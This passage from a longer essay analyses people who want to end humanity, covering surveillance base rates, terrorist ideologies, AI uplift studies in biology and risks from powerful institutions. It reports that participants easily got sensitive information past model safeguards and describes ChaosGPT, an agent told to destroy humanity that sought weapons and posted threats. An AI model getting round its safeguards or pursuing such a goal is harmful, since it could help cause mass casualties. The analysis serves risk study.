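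Meggitt says that several influential books on the Islamic State have encouraged people to see terrorism as apocalyptic, including one by Jessica Stern and J. M. Berger, on whom Torres relies. In August 2014 General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the Islamic State had an "apocalyptic, end-of-days strategic vision" and would eventually have to be defeated. Humanities Futures' *Apocalyptic Politics* treats the remark as a sign that the group's beliefs had become part of the case for American military action.

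Much of the Islamic State's talk about the end of the world has a more practical explanation. Pregill (2016) finds that the group's claim to be fulfilling an apocalyptic timetable was particularly good at attracting foreign fighters. Traditional prophecies give the "stranger" a prominent part in the last days, so a young man who travelled to Syria could see himself as that stranger. The prophecies also name places in Syria, above all Dabiq, the Islamic counterpart of Armageddon, so the group could present its victories there as prophecy coming true.

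Apocalyptic propaganda like the Islamic State's only works on people who find it credible, and some of those who produced it probably believed it too. But even a fighter who believed every word expected his own side to win the final battle, so he had no reason to kill everyone. Treating the group as omnicidal would therefore be a false alarm whether or not its members were sincere. It was still a very violent group, which was clear without any theory about the apocalypse.

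Meggitt notes that few terrorist attacks in recent decades have killed more than a hundred people, and that none has threatened the existence of anyone but its victims. That is a fair reply to people who call today's terrorists an existential threat. It is a weaker reply to Torres, who worries about what terrorists could do with better weapons, because past death tolls are a poor guide to that.

### What a list of names can tell us

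As Knutsson noted, a list like the one in Torres's 2018 survey will miss people who keep quiet about wanting to end humanity. It will also include people who talk of doing so only to shock, to recruit or to feel important. The Gaia Liberation Front may be an example, since its statement of purpose could be satire.

A less obvious problem is how the names got onto the list. We know what Harris wrote in his diaries because he murdered people and investigators read them. Other teenagers have surely written that they want to kill mankind and then grown up without killing anyone, and nobody has read their diaries. The survey therefore shows that some killers wrote such things first, but a police officer holding a diary would need to know what share of the people who write them go on to kill, which can't be worked out from the survey.

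The survey also gives no rate for the population as a whole, and any attempt to find such people in advance depends heavily on that rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people in a country of 100 million are truly omnicidal, and that a test catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. The test would find 99 of the 100 but also flag about 100,000 innocent people, so a flagged person would have only about a one in a thousand chance of being dangerous. For a flagged person to have an even chance of being dangerous, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in a million.

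The country could give a second test of the same quality to everyone who failed the first. That would leave about 98 dangerous people and 100 innocent ones, a far better ratio than after one test. But the calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, and an innocent, lonely man who writes violent fiction might well fail both. Even the first test is far more accurate than we should expect a real one to be. To know that a test catches 99 percent of omnicidal people, its designers would have to try it on a large number of them, and there are too few known cases to do that.

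### The case for watching everyone

Torres made a case for mass surveillance in a podcast interview, *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence* (2019). The argument builds on a premise from 2016, that dangerous technologies are becoming both more powerful and easier to get, and concludes that the usual methods of preventing crime would stop working. The threat of prison deters most would-be murderers, but not someone who wants to die along with everyone else. Police normally learn from one crime how to prevent the next, which they could not do if the first killed everyone. The remaining options are to give up the technologies, along with the cures and conveniences they bring, or to spot the person before they act.

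Seen this way, investigating 100,000 false alarms might be well worth the money. If each one took an investigator one working day to clear up, the work would occupy about 400 investigators for a year, which a large country could afford. Almost everyone would approve of the spending if even one of the 99 could really have ended humanity.

Whether the test is worth using depends on what happens to the people it flags. A day of discreet inquiry would do them little harm, but losing a job or going to prison would be a disaster for 100,000 innocent people. A government frightened of extinction would be under constant pressure to go further than an inquiry, because releasing the wrong person could lead to everyone's death. The test is also worth using only if the 99 have some way of killing everyone. Otherwise, the country has put 100,000 people under suspicion to find 99 who could at worst have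 committed ordinary murders.

Torres also argued in the interview that the surveillance must be "asymmetrical", meaning that the watchers can see more of the citizens than the citizens can see of them. The security reason is that a would-be destroyer could learn to evade a system that everyone can inspect. But the asymmetry also removes the main protection against abuse, because people under suspicion couldn't check how the watchers had chosen them.

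Torres and the interviewer discussed false positives and the danger of dystopian government, and Torres then made a case for a benevolent superintelligence that would govern us. Such a ruler might judge intentions better than a police force does, and might not abuse its power. But Torres had earlier ranked superintelligence as the greatest long-term threat, so building one to protect us from a few hundred murderous people only makes sense if we have already dealt with that larger threat. The interviewer asked why anyone should advocate something so fantastical, and the two discussed whether giving up technology is any more realistic. That is a reasonable question, but both ideas could be unrealistic.

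### Whether the research is itself a danger

Torres's other 2018 paper, in *Futures*, deals with the worry that studying these agents could spread dangerous ideas. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) calls this kind of problem an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

A survey of motives is much less dangerous than instructions for making a pathogen, because knowing that Harris hated mankind doesn't help anyone destroy it. The survey could still do harm by making an angry reader feel less alone or part of a tradition, and some people would like to be named in it. Details of which weapons the people it describes favoured, and why, are riskier than details of their beliefs.

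Torres was probably right to publish both papers. Most of the material was already public, and the people trying to prevent attacks had more to learn from seeing it in one place than the few who might carry them out.

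## From wish to capability: AI, biotechnology and powerful institutions

Torres's worry about omnicidal people rests on the premises that some people want everyone dead and that technology is giving more people the means to kill everyone. If both are true, the danger grows as access to the technology spreads, even if people are no more murderous than before.

If N people have the means, and each has an independent chance p of acting in a given year, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a million, that chance is about 1 percent a year for ten thousand people and about 63 percent for a million.

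In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos uses the same formula to estimate a civilization's median survival time in years as roughly 0.7 / (N × p). To guess how large N might become, he counted the scientists who had published at least five articles on genetic techniques in eight years and found nearly 180,000. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives each of 180,000 people a one-in-a-million yearly chance of creating a civilization-ending plague, and gets a median of 3.8 years. If creating the plague also cost a billion dollars, only 2,755 people and families could afford it, and the median would rise to 251 years.

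The answer depends heavily on who counts as having access. Sotos counts only people who can obtain a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. For nuclear weapons he puts N at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though many people know roughly how the bombs work. His 180,000 scientists would count only if someone discovered a technique that does not yet exist. His p is also broader than Torres's omnicidal wish, because it includes accidents and incompetence.

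Torres defended the premise about technology in *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019), an essay in *Nautilus* magazine. "Omniviolence" is the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word for what could follow if anyone can attack anyone, anywhere. Torres argued that the number of killers needed to cause a given number of deaths is falling. But Torres conceded that new technologies might empower people less than expected, or that defences might stay ahead of weapons, either of which would keep N small.

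The formula also assumes that each person's chance of acting is independent of everyone else's, which is doubtful because nobody knows p. If p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, the average is still one in a million, but the yearly chance of disaster with a million people falls from 63 percent to 43 percent, because there is an even chance that nobody would ever act. A shared cause could also raise everyone's p at once. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that AI is creating the social conditions that have historically preceded political violence, partly by disrupting labour markets. If so, AI could raise both N and p, though very little political violence is omnicidal.

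Access is also not distributed at random. Someone who can engineer a microbe has usually trained for years among colleagues who might notice something wrong, which should make p lower for experts than for the public. But someone who already wants to destroy the world could train for that purpose, and in Sotos's model one such person is enough.

### Finding accomplices

In *Existential Terrorism*, Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman (2023) think that among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. They are reassured that a lone person would currently find this much harder than a group would, and that a group's members usually have to share its aim.

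This narrows the field a great deal. If one person in a million wants everyone dead, someone who asked people at random would have to approach about a million before finding a partner, and any of them might call the police. The internet makes the search easier, for the police as well. A shared ideology makes it easier still, so Kallenborn and Ackerman look for ideologies that could hold an omnicidal group together. They find three:

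- Cathartic utopianism is the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Aum Shinrikyo and James Ellison's militia are examples. Only believers who think they must do the destroying themselves are dangerous.
- Extreme environmentalism includes the Gaia Liberation Front and the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, who said he would press a button and sacrifice himself if it meant that millions of people would die.
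- Strong negative utilitarianism provides a reason to end all human life, but Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it.

These closely match three of Torres's types. Kallenborn and Ackerman thank Torres for drawing their attention to negative utilitarianism and cite the 2017 textbook, though not the 2018 survey. They leave out the idiosyncratic actor, the type Torres thought might have the most potential members. Eric Harris found one accomplice, but for a school massacre, which took far less skill than ending humanity would.

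Aum is a partial exception to the rule about shared aims. Nakamura, the recruit whom Juergensmeyer interviewed, thought he had joined a refuge from the coming war. A leader who lies to his followers can use the labour of people who would be horrified by his plan, as long as a few insiders know the truth.

### Attack, sabotage and side effects

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways in which terrorists could cause existential harm. The most obvious is an attack, either with a weapon of their own or by provoking states into using theirs. Kallenborn and Ackerman think an engineered disease is the only existing kind of weapon that terrorists could plausibly make and use on this scale by themselves. Doing so would still take extraordinary skill, and experts disagree about whether the remaining technical obstacles will be overcome.

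Terrorists might also sabotage something that protects humanity. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, someone could indirectly kill everyone by wrecking the mission to deflect it. Such sabotage might take only modest skill, but it would work only if a catastrophe were already on its way and there were no time for a second attempt to prevent it. If terrorists disrupted a climate summit, governments could hold another one a few weeks later.

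The third route is systemic harm, which can happen without anyone wanting to end the world. Ordinary terrorists might frighten governments into banning research that would later have stopped a natural pandemic, or into releasing a dangerous AI to hunt them down. A list of omnicidal people would not identify these attackers, who might want only a change of government. This route is also a reason to avoid the mass surveillance that Torres considered, since Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that monitoring introduced after an attack could develop into totalitarian rule.

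They judge that the chance of terrorists doing such harm by any route is "extremely low" for now and for some years to come. They call their ratings of the three routes preliminary and name AI among the advances that could lower the barriers considerably.

### A chain of difficult steps

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson reached a compatible conclusion about biological weapons in *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* (2020). They model an attack as a chain of steps, from having the idea to carrying it out on a global scale without getting caught. An attacker has to complete every step, and each is harder with fewer resources. Weak actors are far more numerous, but the few powerful ones are more likely to complete the whole chain.

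To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack takes five steps, and an amateur has a 10 percent chance of completing each one, while a state programme has a 90 percent chance. The amateur would then succeed once in 100,000 attempts, and the programme 59 percent of the time. About 89,000 amateurs would have to try for the chance of at least one success to equal the programme's.

Unlike an omnicidal amateur, a state programme rarely wants to kill everyone. The people most willing to do so usually have no laboratory, and those most able to do it have the most to lose. The disgruntled postdoc in the title is worrying because he could use an institution's equipment to act on a private grudge. In Torres's terms he is an idiosyncratic actor, but a search for lonely outsiders would miss him.

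How much AI would help the amateur depends on how many of the five steps in the chain it makes easier. Doubling the chance of success at one step would double the overall chance, while doubling it at all five would make overall success 32 times as likely.

### How far AI helps beginners

AI helps beginners a great deal on tasks done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little or no biological experience difficult problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and the beginners with AI outscored them on three. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study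 had only 57 participants, and answering questions correctly doesn't show that someone could grow anything in a laboratory.

A larger trial tested laboratory work directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 beginners eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading AI models of the time. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

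This result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people in either group succeeded that the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before failing. The models ran without some of the safety filters that public users face, which should have made them more helpful. One of the models was Claude Opus 4, which the AI company Anthropic had released with extra protections against weapons-related use as a precaution.

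The trial was also easier than a real attempt in important ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain materials in secret. They never had to combine their separate tasks into one project. None of the tasks came close to making something that could kill everyone.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations to learn why the models had helped so little, and found that the models had often given bad advice. The original analysis counted 56 participants with AI as having chosen the right materials for one task, but only 29 of them ended up using materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work, was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. Rodriguez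 and colleagues, who work with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* against relying on lab inexperience for security.

The British government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions but still struggled with a complete design task. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, head of the security service MI5, warned that AI could change the biological threat but said the outcome he feared had not yet happened, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

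The known cases of suspicious use involve trained people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. EconoTimes counts five instances of biological work with potential weapons applications, and notes that Anthropic did not claim the users meant harm. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) describes the people Anthropic blocked as scientists. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told The New York Times (2026) that Russia, China and North Korea still develop biological weapons and that their researchers must not have access to such capable models. His concern fits the chain model, in which AI could increase the danger most by helping people who can already complete most of the steps.

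Trained users are also hard to sort by motive. In *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, Anthropic notes that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Someone who writes that humanity is a cancer may reveal his motive, but a scientist's motive is usually not clear from a question about a vaccine.

All this weakens the reasoning behind Kallenborn and Ackerman's verdict more than the verdict itself. They relied on the shortage of expertise, and expertise is becoming easier to get. But nobody has shown that AI can enable an unskilled person to make an ordinary biological weapon, let alone one that could end humanity. "Extremely low" is still the best estimate for beginners acting alone, but the 2025 trial is no longer good evidence for that estimate because people can now use much better models.

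### Handing the job to a machine

An AI system can also act on someone's behalf. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, a program that used a language model to pursue goals step by step, and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but achieved nothing. The project may well have been a joke, so it is weak evidence that its creator would have pressed a doomsday button.

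Even a request made as a joke would be dangerous if the AI given it were capable of carrying it out. Such an AI would also remove much of the reassurance that Kallenborn and Ackerman find in the need for a group. It would replace accomplices by planning the work, doing the analysis and running the equipment, and unlike human recruits it would not need to share the user's ideology. The user would still have to find an AI that did not refuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining AI systems with specialized biological software may create abilities that tests of either one alone would miss.

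Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort such catastrophes by who, if anyone, intended to kill. The first category is unintentional omnicide, followed by omnicide intended by states, institutions, individuals and the AI itself. A catastrophe that fits several categories goes into the earliest one.

They do not cite Torres, and they use "intentional" much more broadly than Torres uses "omnicidal". Their term covers cases where someone intends to kill some people and nearly everyone dies as a result. In their story about states, automated defences turn border disputes into a world war that nobody wanted. Torres would classify that as error, because no one meant to end humanity.

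Only their story about individuals features people who set out to kill everyone. Some want justice for past evils, including harm to the environment, some want to end suffering, and some want the ultimate feeling of power. All of these motives have counterparts in Torres's survey. A fourth group wants to clear the way for AI to replace humanity and has no obvious place among Torres's human types. The stories are fiction and are not evidence of how common such people are or will become, but they suggest that a list of motives from 2018 may need additions.

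### The people who build the button

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the search for omnicidal individuals is misdirected. In *Agents of Doom*, a 2021 article for BBC Future, he argued that a few powerful institutions create most of the danger. CSER, the university's centre for the study of existential risk, quotes him describing the common source as "secretive, unchecked, power". In remarks that the Burlington Gazette reproduced, he named the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry.

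These institutions want security or profit, not human extinction, but they accept risks that fall largely on other people. They therefore don't count as omnicidal under the doomsday button test, even though they are the ones building the means of destruction. The United States and Russia hold almost 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, and no individual misanthrope has anything comparable.

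The access formula lends support to Kemp's argument. Suppose each of two leaders has a 1 percent chance a year of starting a war that ends civilization. Together they create a risk of about 2 percent a year, the same as 20,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance a year of ending civilization. The 1 percent is invented, but a leader in a nuclear crisis faces pressures and false alarms that an ordinary citizen with a grudge does not.

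The omnicidal individual still matters despite Kemp's objection. When only a few actors control a dangerous technology, N stays small, so breaking up concentrated power could make things worse if it spread the means of destruction. Institutions can also make individuals more dangerous. A company that releases a powerful biological tool may only want to sell it, but one of its customers could, like Harris, want to kill everyone.

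In the 2023 chapter, Torres takes up Kemp's idea by asking who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe happened. Torres concludes that the two approaches should be combined, because humanity has to deal with both phenomena to get through the century. Combining them seems right, since Kemp explains who makes the means available and Torres explains who might use them to kill everyone.

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann study people who combine manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, and who gain control of powerful institutions. Hitler and Stalin are their clearest examples. Neither wanted human extinction, but a ruler like them might accept an enormous risk of it, or start a war he could not stop. Althaus and Baumann want better ways to detect these traits and keep such people out of power.

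Screening future leaders is more practical than screening everyone. A test with the same 0.1 percent false alarm rate that put 100,000 innocent people under suspicion in a whole country would wrongly flag only about ten of 10,000 candidates for high office. Those ten would lose a chance at power but keep their liberty. However, manipulative people may be good at passing tests, and a ruler already in office could refuse to take one. Screening would have to begin early in a candidate's career and be run by people the candidate could not dismiss.
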